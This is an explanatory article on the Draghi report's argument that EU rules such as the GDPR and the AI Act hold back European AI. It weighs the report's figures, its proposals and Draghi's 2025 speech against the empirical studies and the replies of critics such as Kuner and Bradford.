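# The Draghi report's argument that EU regulation hampers European AI

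## What does the Draghi report say about regulation and AI?

The Draghi report is the usual name for *The future of European competitiveness*, a study of the European Union's economy by Mario Draghi, who led the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and the Italian government from 2021 to 2022. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive, which proposes its laws), asked him for it in September 2023. The European Commission's page *The future of European competitiveness* lists slowing productivity, demographic change, rising energy costs and stronger competition from abroad as the reasons. The Commission presents the report as Draghi's "personal vision", and it has no legal force. It was published in September 2024 in two parts. Part A sets out a strategy in under 70 pages, and Part B adds more than 300 pages of analysis and recommendations. Both parts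 are mostly about investment, energy, research, defence and trade, and regulation is one of many themes that recur in them.

When Draghi discusses AI regulation, he mainly means two laws. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and governs almost any handling of data about identifiable people. A company needs a legal ground, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", to collect or use such data. It must state a purpose, keep no more data than the purpose requires, and let people see, correct and in many cases erase what it holds about them. National data protection authorities enforce the law and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more. The GDPR affects AI developers early in development, because text collected from the web contains many personal details, and training a model on them counts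 as processing personal data.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk:

- **Banned practices** include social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation.
- **High-risk AI systems**, for example in hiring, credit or medical devices, may go on sale only after the provider has set up risk management, checked its training data, documented the system, arranged for human oversight and completed a conformity assessment. For many systems the provider carries out that assessment itself.
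- **Systems with transparency duties**, such as chatbots, must let people know that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Everything else**, spam filters for instance, escapes with hardly any new duties.

Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025 and most high-risk rules from August 2026. High-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulated,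 such as medical devices, had until August 2027. The EU has since moved the high-risk dates.

### The causal chain

Draghi's account of Europe's weakness in AI, in chapter 2 of Part A, starts with a productivity gap that predates AI. Labour productivity in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, but has since fallen below 80%. Draghi attributes the fall mainly to the internet, because Europe produced few internet companies and was slow to adopt their products. As evidence, he cites a comparison that excludes the main computing and communications sectors. On that measure, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019, and he treats even that gap as close to zero once the rest of the EU is included. He concedes that this method may understate technology's role, since American banks and professional services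 also gained a good deal from digital tools.

Draghi argues that Europe did not catch up afterwards because its industry did not change. The three American companies that spent most on research were carmakers and drug companies in the 2000s, software and hardware companies in the 2010s, and digital companies in the 2020s. In Europe, carmakers dominated throughout. European companies invested in technologies they already knew, which had little growth left, and the low growth gave nobody a reason to invest in anything else. Economists call this the "middle technology trap".

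Draghi argues that regulation holds back young companies in the EU. A company that outgrows its home country faces different rules in each of the others, so it has less to gain from expanding within the EU than in the United States. Draghi suggests that this also reduces demand for venture capital (money that investors put into young companies in return for shares), because companies with poor growth prospects ask for less of it. Funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for those in the United States. The usual explanation is a shortage of supply, but Draghi thinks the causality is "likely more complex", with weak demand accounting for part of the shortfall. Ambitious companies also move abroad. Of the 147 "unicorns" (start-ups that later reached a value above $1 billion) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority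 to the United States. In the foreword to *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi rounds this to "close to 30%" and attributes it to "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" and the failure to commercialise research.

The whole regulatory argument depends on the claim that divergent rules weaken demand for finance, which Part A does not measure. The unicorn count shows that companies left but cannot show why. In Part B of *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi gives a more balanced account of supply and demand. He limits the demand explanation to "some Member States" and also describes a supply problem, noting that since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion and the EU has had 11. He adds that some companies move abroad because they list their shares on a foreign exchange or because a foreign buyer acquires them.

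Draghi argues that regulation also holds back the use of AI, not only its invention. He says national rules, tax compliance and obligations that begin at a certain size all encourage ordinary companies to stay small, and small companies adopt AI less. In 2023, 30% of large EU businesses had adopted it, against 7% of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Large companies can spread the fixed cost over more revenue, and they have more data to work with.

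### Five ways in which rules hold companies back

Part A lists five ways regulation hampers technology companies, and some are much more relevant to AI than others.

Patents are first on the list. An inventor who wants protection across Europe faces complex and costly procedures in fragmented national systems, and many don't apply. In Part B, Draghi reports that 9% of SMEs in the EU own a patent, trademark or registered design, compared with more than 55% of large companies, though he attributes this partly to a lack of expertise. He proposes that every member state join the Unitary Patent, a single patent valid across the participating countries. This would help AI start-ups and other companies equally.

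Draghi also criticises the EU's precautionary approach to regulating technology. He counts around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. Many of the laws prescribe in advance how a company must behave, instead of penalising it once something has gone wrong. His example is the AI Act's computing threshold, which "some state-of-the-art models already exceed". He doesn't develop the objection, but elsewhere in the chapter he estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown two- to threefold each year, mainly because of the computing power they need. A fixed threshold therefore catches more models over time. However, the Act lets the Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

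Differences between countries are the third channel. Companies hesitate to open subsidiaries across the EU because requirements vary, there are many agencies, and national authorities add their own demands to EU laws, a practice known as "gold-plating". Draghi's main digital example is the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state but lets governments set their own rules in 15 areas. A child can consent to the use of personal data at 13 in Belgium or Denmark, at 15 in France and at 16 in Germany or Ireland. By Draghi's count, Germany alone has 16 data protection authorities. The GDPR itself permits much of this variation, and national ministers resisted further harmonisation in December 2023, so this part of the complaint about EU regulation is largely about national governments.

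Limits on storing and processing data affect AI most directly. Draghi writes that they raise compliance costs and hinder the creation of large, integrated data sets for training. He contrasts Europe with the United States, where private companies assemble the data, and with China, where central institutions can do so. Competition law may also discourage companies in the same industry from pooling their data. In health research, for example, the GDPR offers ways to use patients' data, but member states have adopted them unevenly, and drug companies cannot access many existing electronic records.

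Finally, public procurement rules for cloud services differ between countries, and providers face high ongoing costs to comply with all of them. This affects AI developers indirectly, as cloud customers. Three American companies account for about 65% of European cloud sales, while the largest European provider accounts for 2%.

Draghi concludes from these five channels that "only larger companies – which are often non-EU based" can afford to comply, and that some young companies may choose not to operate in the EU at all. The reasoning is about fixed costs. Part B cites estimates of up to €500,000 for an SME to comply with the GDPR and up to €10 million for a large organisation. A company with billions in revenue will hardly notice €10 million, but an SME could pay several engineers with €500,000. The GDPR exempts SMEs from few of its duties. The AI Act's computing threshold is an odd example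 of the burden on small companies, because it affects only developers who can afford enormous training runs. If the AI Act hurts European start-ups, it is more likely to do so through its high-risk rules, which Part A does not discuss.

### Where the GDPR and the AI Act overlap

Part B discusses the two laws together at the end of its analysis of AI, after several paragraphs on money, talent and the cloud. Draghi calls their ambitions "commendable" but worries that their complexity, and the risk of "overlaps and inconsistencies" between them, can hold back European developers. Companies unsure what the law requires might miss the early rounds of AI innovation, and in a winner-takes-most market they might not get another chance. He sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between strong safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment, yet he also wants the lighter rules to leave consumer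 standards unchanged. These positions are consistent only if a fair part of the present burden is duplication, uncertainty or national variation that protects nobody. Part B's claim about the AI Act is therefore narrower than the claim that Europe protects its citizens too much.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) singles out this overlap when it summarises Draghi's warning about excessive burdens, but Draghi gives little evidence of the overlap. He refers the reader to the governance chapter for details, but its pages on simplification examine the GDPR, sustainability reporting and packaging waste, and leave out the AI Act. The only statistic on duplication in Part A comes from the employers' federation BusinessEurope, which found duplication across 169 requirements in 13 EU laws. Part B shows that this finding comes from a study of industrial permitting.

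A third law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. A study for the European Parliament lists it among the laws whose combined effect on European AI has raised questions, though it accepts that each law has a legitimate aim. The problem could arise, for example, at a recruitment agency that writes its own program for ranking job applicants, uses it on its own candidates and sells copies to other employers. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the program, copies the candidates' files and tampers with the ranking so that women drop to the bottom, the agency has to file three reports.

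| Law | What the agency reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | The exploited flaw | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | September 2026 |
| GDPR | The breach of personal data | 72 hours | Data protection authority | May 2018 |
| AI Act | The serious incident, here unlawful discrimination | 15 days in the ordinary case | Market surveillance authority | August 2026 under the original timetable |

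BusinessEurope's *Simplification of the Digital Rulebook* (2025) complains of this overlap, contrasting the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline with the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour one. The laws can also conflict when there has been no attack. The agency may need to know candidates' ethnicity or health to check its program for bias, as the AI Act requires, but the GDPR in principle forbids it to process such data. The lawmakers foresaw some of these problems. The AI Act contains a narrow exception for detecting bias, and a product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's. But one attack still requires three procedures, and a small agency would probably need a lawyer to find the exceptions.

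### What Draghi proposed

Draghi asks for simpler GDPR rules, especially for SMEs, uniform enforcement across member states, and the removal of overlaps with the AI Act. He does not say which articles should change. He wants a fast review of the main AI laws at regular intervals, for example every three years, because technology can quickly make rules obsolete. He also wants to harmonise the national "sandboxes", where companies can try out new products under regulators' supervision, and to use what companies learn there to find rules that get in the way.

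The relief for small companies goes further. The Commission had already announced a 25% cut in reporting obligations, and Draghi would raise it to as much as 50% for SMEs and extend the lighter treatment to companies somewhat above the SME limit. He also proposes a thorough study of how digital laws affect small companies, so that the EU can exempt SMEs from rules that only large companies can manage. A new Commission vice-president would oversee the simplification of all EU law, starting with at least six months of testing existing rules before the Commission proposed new ones.

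Of the seven proposals in the chapter on computing and AI, one asks for simpler data and AI rules, and another would stop governments from adding to the GDPR and the AI Act where cloud services are concerned. Other proposals do not involve lighter rules. Europe owns three of the world's ten fastest supercomputers through a joint public programme called EuroHPC, and has used them mostly for science. Draghi would expand them for AI training and let start-ups use them free of charge in exchange for equity options, royalties or dividends. He would also fund AI models for ten sectors, including cars, robotics, energy, farming, defence and health care. Companies in each sector would contribute data and be protected from competition law while doing so. To carry this out, he recommends an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act", a new law in addition to the hundred or so existing technology laws.

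The diagnosis has similar proportions. Part B names eight root causes of Europe's weak innovation:

1. low private spending on research
2. public research money that achieves too little
3. poor cooperation across borders
4. too few universities at the very top
5. underdeveloped regional clusters of companies and researchers
6. a financial system ill suited to risky ventures
7. "other barriers", among them regulation
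8. slow adoption of new technology

For AI in particular, Draghi points to the gap in venture investment, which was $8 billion in the EU in 2023 against $68 billion in the United States, and to specialists leaving for higher American salaries. Industrial electricity costs two to three times as much in the EU as in the United States, which matters for data centres. Draghi also estimates that Europe needs at least €750 billion to €800 billion a year in additional investment to meet all its goals, which is more than simplifying the GDPR could free up.

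Lawfare, an American legal analysis site, judged that Draghi "stops short of directly opposing digital regulation". When presenting the report, Draghi himself said "This is not about deregulation", in a text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce. He wanted a better balance between caution and innovation, and consistent application of the rules. He was blunter at the press conference. Table.Media's *Draghi on EU digital policy* (2024) quotes him as saying there that Europe proclaims innovation and then does "everything we can to keep it at a low level", and its headline quotes him as saying "We are killing our small businesses". The report's own language on the AI Act is much more guarded than these remarks from the launch.

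### The speech of September 2025

A year later, Draghi was much less guarded. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, on 16 September 2025, Draghi (2025) reviewed the EU's progress on his recommendations and found it too slow. He asked for more ambition in three areas of technology policy: regulation, barriers to growth across borders, and the use of AI in industry. He also discussed energy prices, state aid and common debt.

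Draghi said that "radical simplification" of the GDPR was one of the clearest demands among European companies, and he endorsed it. He wanted to simplify both the law itself and the extra requirements that member states add to it, whereas in 2024 he had focused on uneven application. He also now described the practical problem for AI developers, who need vast amounts of public web data but face costly delays because they are unsure whether they may lawfully use it. He cited research that put the extra cost of data for EU companies at about 20%. The only changes then under discussion were some relief from record-keeping and an extension of SME exemptions to somewhat larger companies, which he thought far too little.

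In 2024 Draghi criticised the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models, but by 2025 he no longer objected to that part of the law. In his view, the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and the codes of practice that most major developers had signed, together with the Commission's guidelines, had clarified responsibilities. Euronews (2025) noted that he did not criticise the codes. He was now concerned about the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, which were then eleven months away. He wanted the EU to pause them "until we better understand the drawbacks".

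The report had recommended something milder, that the Commission postpone new initiatives that were especially harmful to innovation or to SMEs. Draghi was now applying the idea to a law that Parliament and the member states had already adopted. He offered no evidence about the high-risk rules themselves, and could hardly have done so, since nobody had yet had to comply with them. He argued for waiting because of that uncertainty. He also said that enforcement more broadly should rest on ex post assessment, with regulators judging models by their real-world capabilities and "demonstrated risks". The high-risk rules instead require the provider to show that a system is safe before selling it. Draghi's approach to enforcement would replace that requirement, while a pause would only delay it.

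## Does the evidence show that EU rules slow European AI?

There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR costs companies money, but the evidence that EU rules have slowed AI is much weaker. This is because most studies measure something else, such as cloud storage, phone apps or venture deals, and because the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Draghi report's most quoted numbers, its counts of laws and regulators, are the least informative.

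### Counts of laws and regulators

The figure of around 100 technology laws comes from Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels. According to the Centre for European Reform, Bruegel's 2024 mapping found more than 100 digital regulations in areas such as cybersecurity, e-commerce and data. The mapping also includes laws that mainly provide funding, such as the regulation behind the EuroHPC supercomputers. The figure of 270 regulators comes from the research firm Cullen International, whose *Draghi competitiveness report* (2024) describes them as agencies that oversee digital networks across the member states. That is about ten per country, so a company that operates only in Portugal does not deal with most of them.

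The comparison of 13,000 EU acts with 3,500 American ones is worse. Draghi's own breakdown of the EU total for 2019 to 2024 is as follows:

| Type of EU act | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary legislative acts, agreed by Parliament and the member states | 515 |
| Other legislative acts | 2,431 |
| Delegated acts, in which the Commission supplements or amends details of a law | 954 |
| Implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law | 5,713 |
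| Other acts | 3,442 |

Fewer than a quarter of these EU acts are legislative. The nearest American equivalent of delegated and implementing acts is the rules that federal agencies issue, roughly 3,000 a year, which the American total leaves out. Adding six years of these rules would make the American total larger than the EU's. The comparison also omits American state laws and the national laws of EU countries. Even the American figure of 3,500 is hard to interpret, since Congress passed only about 1,000 public laws in those years. The figure probably includes bills that Congress folded into larger ones.

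Draghi warns in *The future of European competitiveness* that different political and legal systems obscure direct comparisons, and he mentions a further 2,000 American resolutions. Others often leave out the warning when they cite his figures. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, repeats the total as "approximately 13 000 legislative acts". *Rules Without End*, from the free-market think tank ECIPE, looks at the content of the rules instead and finds nearly 2,500 new restrictions on data and privacy in less than a decade. That better measures how much the law requires of companies, but it doesn't show what compliance costs or whether anyone builds less AI as a result.

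### What companies report

Draghi also writes that 55% of SMEs name regulatory obstacles and administrative burden as their greatest challenge. The figure appears to come from Flash Eurobarometer 486, a survey for the Commission from early 2020. Respondents could pick several problems, so 55% is the share who named regulation as one of them. It was still the most common answer, but the survey covered small businesses of every kind and predates the Commission's AI Act proposal by about a year.

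He cites a more recent survey by the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, in which 61% of EU companies in 2023 called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment. The bank's comparison with the United States is mixed. European companies complained more about sectoral rules, standards and certification as obstacles to trade, while American companies were more likely to list business and labour market regulation among their main barriers.

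In surveys about AI itself, companies most often cite a lack of skills. In a Commission survey of European enterprises in 2020, 57% named difficulty hiring people with the right skills as an obstacle to using AI, and 52% named the cost. Among companies that considered AI but decided against it, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, finds that lack of expertise is the most common reason, ahead of unclear legal consequences and worries about data protection. So legal uncertainty deters some companies, though a company can name it without having looked closely at the law. Simpler rules would also do little for a company that has nobody able to use the technology.

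These obstacles matter a good deal if, as the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Competitiveness the European Way* (2026) argues, AI's economic impact comes mainly from its spread across companies and less from frontier breakthroughs. According to Eurostat, the share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In his 2025 speech, Draghi put adoption at 13% to 21% among SMEs and only about 10% among manufacturers. He also cited the EIB's finding that European companies were adopting advanced technologies at close to the American pace, from a lower base. Adoption sped up while the AI Act was coming into force. It might have risen faster without the Act, but there is no sign of a general halt.

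### The study behind the 20% figure

Draghi's best evidence is the research behind the 20% extra cost of data that he cited in 2025. He didn't name the study, but the figure matches the abstract of the original version of *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024). A February 2026 revision raised the estimate to 22%.

The data come from the billing records of one of the largest cloud providers, which show how much each customer stores and computes every month. The sample has 37,304 companies, a little under half of them in the EU or the United Kingdom. Demirer and colleagues excluded companies that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic, which removes most multinationals. They then used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how European companies' use changed after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018 with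 how it changed among American companies in the same industry and with similar earlier use. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a worldwide fall in cloud prices, does not affect the comparison. Before the GDPR applied, cloud use in the two groups had followed parallel trends.

Two years later, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than the comparison with American companies implied. Because these figures are relative, the European companies did not necessarily delete data. The results also held among start-ups alone and among companies that used no other cloud provider. Lawmakers intended some of the reduction, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping data they don't need.

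Demirer and colleagues inferred the 22% from this behaviour. They estimated how easily companies can replace data with computing, and found that they mostly can't. When the relative price of the two changes by 1%, the ratio in which companies use them changes by only 0.3% to 0.4%. The researchers then calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the shift after 2018. The estimate is 29% for the smallest fifth of companies and 14% for the largest, which fits Draghi's claim that the GDPR weighs more heavily on small companies.

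The effect on total costs is far smaller. Data make up 23% of companies' combined spending on data and computing, so a 22% rise in the cost of data raises the combined cost by only 3.9%. Data and computing are in turn a small part of most businesses' costs.

| | Software | Other services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
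| Share of data and computing in total costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The last row is roughly the product of the two above it. The total across all three industries is about €18.1 billion a year, which is a lot of money but a small percentage. The calculation leaves out the benefits of privacy, any loss of innovation, and fixed costs such as a data protection officer's salary.

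None of this evidence measures effects on AI. The main comparison ends in March 2020, before the generative AI boom, and includes only companies that were already steady cloud customers more than a year before the GDPR applied, so it excludes start-ups founded later. An AI developer also spends a far larger share of its budget on data and computing than an ordinary software company does. If that share were half, the software figures would imply a rise in production costs of a little under 3%, which a start-up would notice but could probably survive.

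Draghi cited the 20% increase in data costs to support his complaint about legal uncertainty over web data. The study can't confirm that complaint, because the billing records don't show which data a company holds or how it uses them. A developer who doesn't know whether training on web pages is lawful risks having to stop, which is a different problem from paying 20% more for data.

### Investment, apps and profits

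*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares investment in technology ventures in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the working paper version, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. This is probably the nearest thing to a test of Draghi's claim that regulation reduces the flow of venture capital to young companies. But the study covers a short period, in which some investors may have waited to see how regulators would behave. It also tests the GDPR as a whole, whereas Draghi's argument is largely about differences between member states.

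ECIPE quotes Luis Garicano, a former member of the European Parliament, as saying that the GDPR coincided with a 50% drop in new apps. That figure matches the findings of a study by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2021). *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of existing apps disappeared and the entry of new ones fell by half. The loss of existing apps may not have mattered much, since many of them had few users. The drop in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. However, because the store is global, it is hard to find a comparison group that the law didn't affect.

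The usual source on GDPR's effect on profits is *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* by Frey and Presidente (2024). They compared companies in the same country and industry that depended to different degrees on European customers. Their 2022 working paper estimated that exposed companies lost 8% of profits and 2% of sales. Small technology companies lost almost twice as large a share of profits, while large ones saw little effect. This is probably where the 15% loss for small technology companies in DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) comes from. The industry association credits the figure to Draghi and blames GDPR "fragmentation". But the study measured exposure to the law itself, so a uniform GDPR might have had much the same effect.

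Other studies have mostly found similar effects. Demirer and colleagues cite studies that found less online tracking, lower e-commerce revenue and more concentration in advertising technology. But they also cite one that found no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks, and another that found the remaining data became more valuable to advertisers on average. The harm to small companies is the most consistent result and the most relevant to AI start-ups.

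There is less direct evidence on fragmentation. Bocconi University's *Regulatory Maze* refers to research linking fragmented regulation to lower productivity, profitability and growth, and presents it as consistent with Draghi's argument. The best-known study with those results, by Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, measured overlap between federal agencies in the United States. It supports the general idea that having several regulators hurts companies more than having one, but companies in both the United States and Europe have that problem.

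### What a high-risk system would cost

For the AI Act there are forecasts instead of measurements. The figure that circulates most is about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. It comes from a 2021 study by the consultancies ICF and Wavestone and the think tank CEPS, which the Commission ordered to support its impact assessment. The study imagined an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated how much staff time each of the Act's requirements would take:

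- €10,733 for accuracy and robustness
- €7,764 for human oversight
- €4,390 for documentation and record-keeping
- €3,627 for information to users
- €2,763 for checks on training data

The total is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost, for a company that does none of this already. That is quite plausible for a new start-up but would be odd for a maker of medical devices, so in that respect the figure is too high for many providers.

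In another respect, the €29,300 figure is much too low, because it leaves out the quality management system the Act also requires. This is a set of documented procedures for design, testing and monitoring. The same study put the cost of setting one up at between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A company with many products can spread that cost, and one in an already regulated industry may already have a system. A start-up with a single €170,000 product and no procedures would pay more for compliance than it paid to develop the product. The final Act allows the very smallest companies a simplified version, but €29,300 is still a poor guide to the burden on small companies, the burden that worries Draghi most.

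Estimates for the whole economy depend heavily on how many systems count as high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE bases its estimate of the AI Act's annual cost on the 2021 study and assumes that the Act covers 10% of AI products. When appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, between 33% and 50% expected their systems to count as high-risk. They may have overestimated, since the law was still a draft and lawmakers later added exemptions. But even a share of 30% would triple DIGITALEUROPE's estimate. All of these figures predate the final law, and nobody can check them against companies' actual costs until the companies have had to comply.

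### Products that arrived late

Draghi spoke in 2025 of costly delays without naming a product, but several delays are documented. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023. The Irish data protection authority, which supervises Google under the GDPR, said it had not received Google's assessment of Bard's privacy risks. Google released Bard in the EU in July, after making changes.

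Meta's delay was longer. In June 2024 it postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, after the same authority asked it to hold off training models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. A limited, text-only version arrived in March 2025, about a year and a half after the first American release. Meta began training on public posts that May, after giving users a clearer way to object. Apple also kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, so neither the GDPR nor the AI Act explains that delay.

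These cases show that EU law can delay the use of AI in Europe by months. They provide little evidence about European developers, because all three companies are American, and a European rival may even have gained from their absence. A company in dispute with a regulator also has an obvious reason to blame the rules for a delay. The delays may do wider harm because European businesses get new tools later than their competitors, but a delay of two months matters much less than one of a year and a half.

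### Did the rules come early enough to matter?

Cassidy (2026), in *America and Europe have taken different routes on trying to ‘control AI’*, calls the results of the American and European approaches "stark". But Europe and the United States differ in so many ways that a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation, though the order of events helps to narrow it down.

Draghi dates the productivity gap to the mid-1990s, but the GDPR did not apply until May 2018. Before that, the EU had a 1995 data protection directive, which each country wrote into its own law, so the rules varied more between countries than they do under the GDPR. The directive may have held back European internet companies, but Draghi does not argue that it did. He suggests that uneven management practices were probably responsible for the slow adoption of computing and communications technology in the late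 1990s and 2000s, especially in small companies. His count of unicorns that moved abroad covers companies founded from 2008 to 2021, and about ten of those fourteen years came before the GDPR applied. Unlike the GDPR, the national differences in company law, tax and insolvency that he criticizes as part of his complaint about the single market are old enough to explain these outcomes.

The timing is less clear for AI models. *The future of European competitiveness* reports that about 70% of foundational AI models since 2017 came from the United States. The GDPR applied for almost all of that period, so it could have contributed to the US lead. But the report also puts Europe's share of worldwide activity at 22% in autonomous robotics and 17% in AI services, and the GDPR applies to both fields. Robots often need less personal data than chatbots, which might account for some of the difference.

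The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, less than six weeks before Draghi published his report. It could have affected what the report measures only if people acted in anticipation of it after the Commission proposed it in April 2021. This is possible, since an investor who expects a company to face heavy costs in three years may decline to fund it today. In appliedAI's survey, 16% of the start-ups said they would consider giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. They were saying what they might do under a draft law, and the survey did not follow up on how many left.

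## How do defenders of the rules and other critics answer?

Hardly anyone in this debate defends the rules exactly as they stand. Most of Draghi's critics agree with him that member states apply the GDPR too inconsistently, and some would cut more of the EU's digital law than he would. The critics disagree with him about what the law is for, how much of Europe's weakness it explains and what would help.

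### A right treated as red tape

Christopher Kuner, a data protection scholar at Maastricht University, responded to Draghi's September 2025 speech in *The Draghi Dilemma*, a post on the blog of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. He accepts the criticism of fragmented enforcement. But he objects that Draghi never mentions that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the protection of personal data, and so makes the GDPR look like red tape that the EU can change at will.

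Kuner also objects that Draghi cites no European scholarship on the GDPR, only the American working paper behind the 20% figure. That paper measures economic efficiency, which was never one of the law's main goals. Kuner draws on the legal scholar Arthur Leff's argument that efficiency is a useless test for activities that pursue other, overriding values. On this view, showing that the GDPR makes data more expensive does not show that the law is flawed.

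The best reply is that protecting a right can be worth the expense and still be more expensive than necessary. The GDPR's own preamble says that the right to data protection is not absolute and must be balanced against other rights. If two rules protect people equally well, the cheaper one is better. No one gets more privacy when two national authorities interpret the same article differently. In 2024 Draghi asked mainly for simpler and more uniform rules, with consumer standards unchanged. European research would not have helped Kuner much either, since Frey and Presidente, who worked at Oxford, also found that the GDPR reduced the profits of small technology companies.

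The objection is stronger against the 2025 speech, in which Draghi called for "radical simplification" without saying which protections he would keep. Kuner takes this to mean changing the GDPR's basic principles, which could lead to challenges before the EU's Court of Justice. He also argues that a radical rewrite would not improve competitiveness quickly, because the original GDPR took several years and attracted thousands of amendments in the European Parliament.

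The European Law Institute's *Simpler, Fairer, More Effective* (2025) tries to satisfy both sides. The institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, took Draghi's criticisms as its starting point and proposed three levels of duties under the GDPR:

| | Large companies with data-driven businesses | Everyone in between | Small organisations that handle data only in day-to-day work |
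|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk processing | Stricter duties | Present GDPR | Present GDPR |
| All other processing | Present GDPR | Present GDPR | Light duties |

A bakery that keeps customers' addresses for deliveries would still need a lawful reason to hold them and would have to keep them secure, but it would be exempt from nearly all its other duties. The largest companies would face mandatory audits, and the law would ban some uses of data even with the person's consent. The European Law Institute argues that these exemptions would help protect rights, because data protection authorities could spend their limited time on serious cases.

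Whether protection would rise overall depends on what the list of high-risk processing includes, because a small organisation would face fewer rules than now for any harmful practice left off it. The light level would also do little for most AI start-ups, because it is meant for organisations whose main business is not data. They would gain more from a separate proposal to settle the legal basis for training AI, which Draghi complained in 2025 was uncertain.

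### Other explanations for the gap

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that critics wrongly blame EU digital regulation for the gap between European and American technology companies. She doesn't dispute that the gap exists. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. She circulated a draft six months before Draghi's report, so she was answering a common view rather than the report itself.

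She offers four other explanations, which The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) summarises. Legal, political and cultural differences divide the European market, and governments apply even common EU rules in different ways, so expanding across borders is costly. European start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, and banks are warier of risk than venture capitalists. Bankruptcy laws favour creditors, which makes failure expensive and discourages people from founding companies. The EU also lacks a common visa scheme that would let skilled foreigners work and move freely between member states.

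Bradford's most persuasive argument is that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, yet Google and Meta had already emerged in the United States by then. Marcelin (2025) repeats the point in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, a briefing for the European Parliament, and concludes that simplification alone probably won't be enough.

Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar whose earlier work linked strict privacy law to Europe's weakness in technology, reviewed the article in Jotwell, an online law journal. He finds the timing argument interesting but says it can be countered. One counterargument is that EU and US law already differed when those companies were young. The EU adopted its data protection directive in 1995, and a year later Congress gave American websites broad immunity for what their users post. The legal scholar Anupam Chander says that this immunity and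 weak privacy law helped Silicon Valley grow. Still, the legal gap was much smaller then than it is now.

Draghi himself names most of Bradford's causes. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, also says that regulation is not the main cause of the innovation gap. ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* blames barriers within the single market and the flow of savings and skills to the United States, and it credits Draghi with a thorough analysis of both. Bradford concedes that the GDPR burdens small companies most. She cites a survey of AI start-ups, which often have few customers of their own to learn from. They must get data elsewhere, and the GDPR makes that more expensive. The dispute is therefore about how much each cause matters, and it affects policy. Bradford would leave the EU's protections of rights in place and reform its investment and immigration rules, whereas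 Draghi would change both.

No study cited by either side estimates how much of the gap each cause explains, and doing so would be hard because the causes overlap. Uneven application of EU rules is part of Bradford's first cause and also one of Draghi's main complaints about regulation. Shallow capital markets are also partly tied to regulation, if Draghi is right that rules reduce the demand for venture capital.

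ECIPE's *Band-Aids on Bureaucracy* uses an invented example to show how obstacles combine. A small French start-up that already meets French requirements wants to sell AI-driven legal services in Germany. It must comply with the GDPR and AI rules, which may differ in Germany because of national additions. It must also comply with Germany's own restrictions on legal services, and other local rules may force it to redesign the product. Because of these costs, it gives up on AI. Simplifying the GDPR would remove only one of the obstacles. ECIPE therefore wants the EU to open national markets for services as well, and cites IMF data that suggest companies in services such as law and accounting face twice the usual cost of expanding across EU borders.

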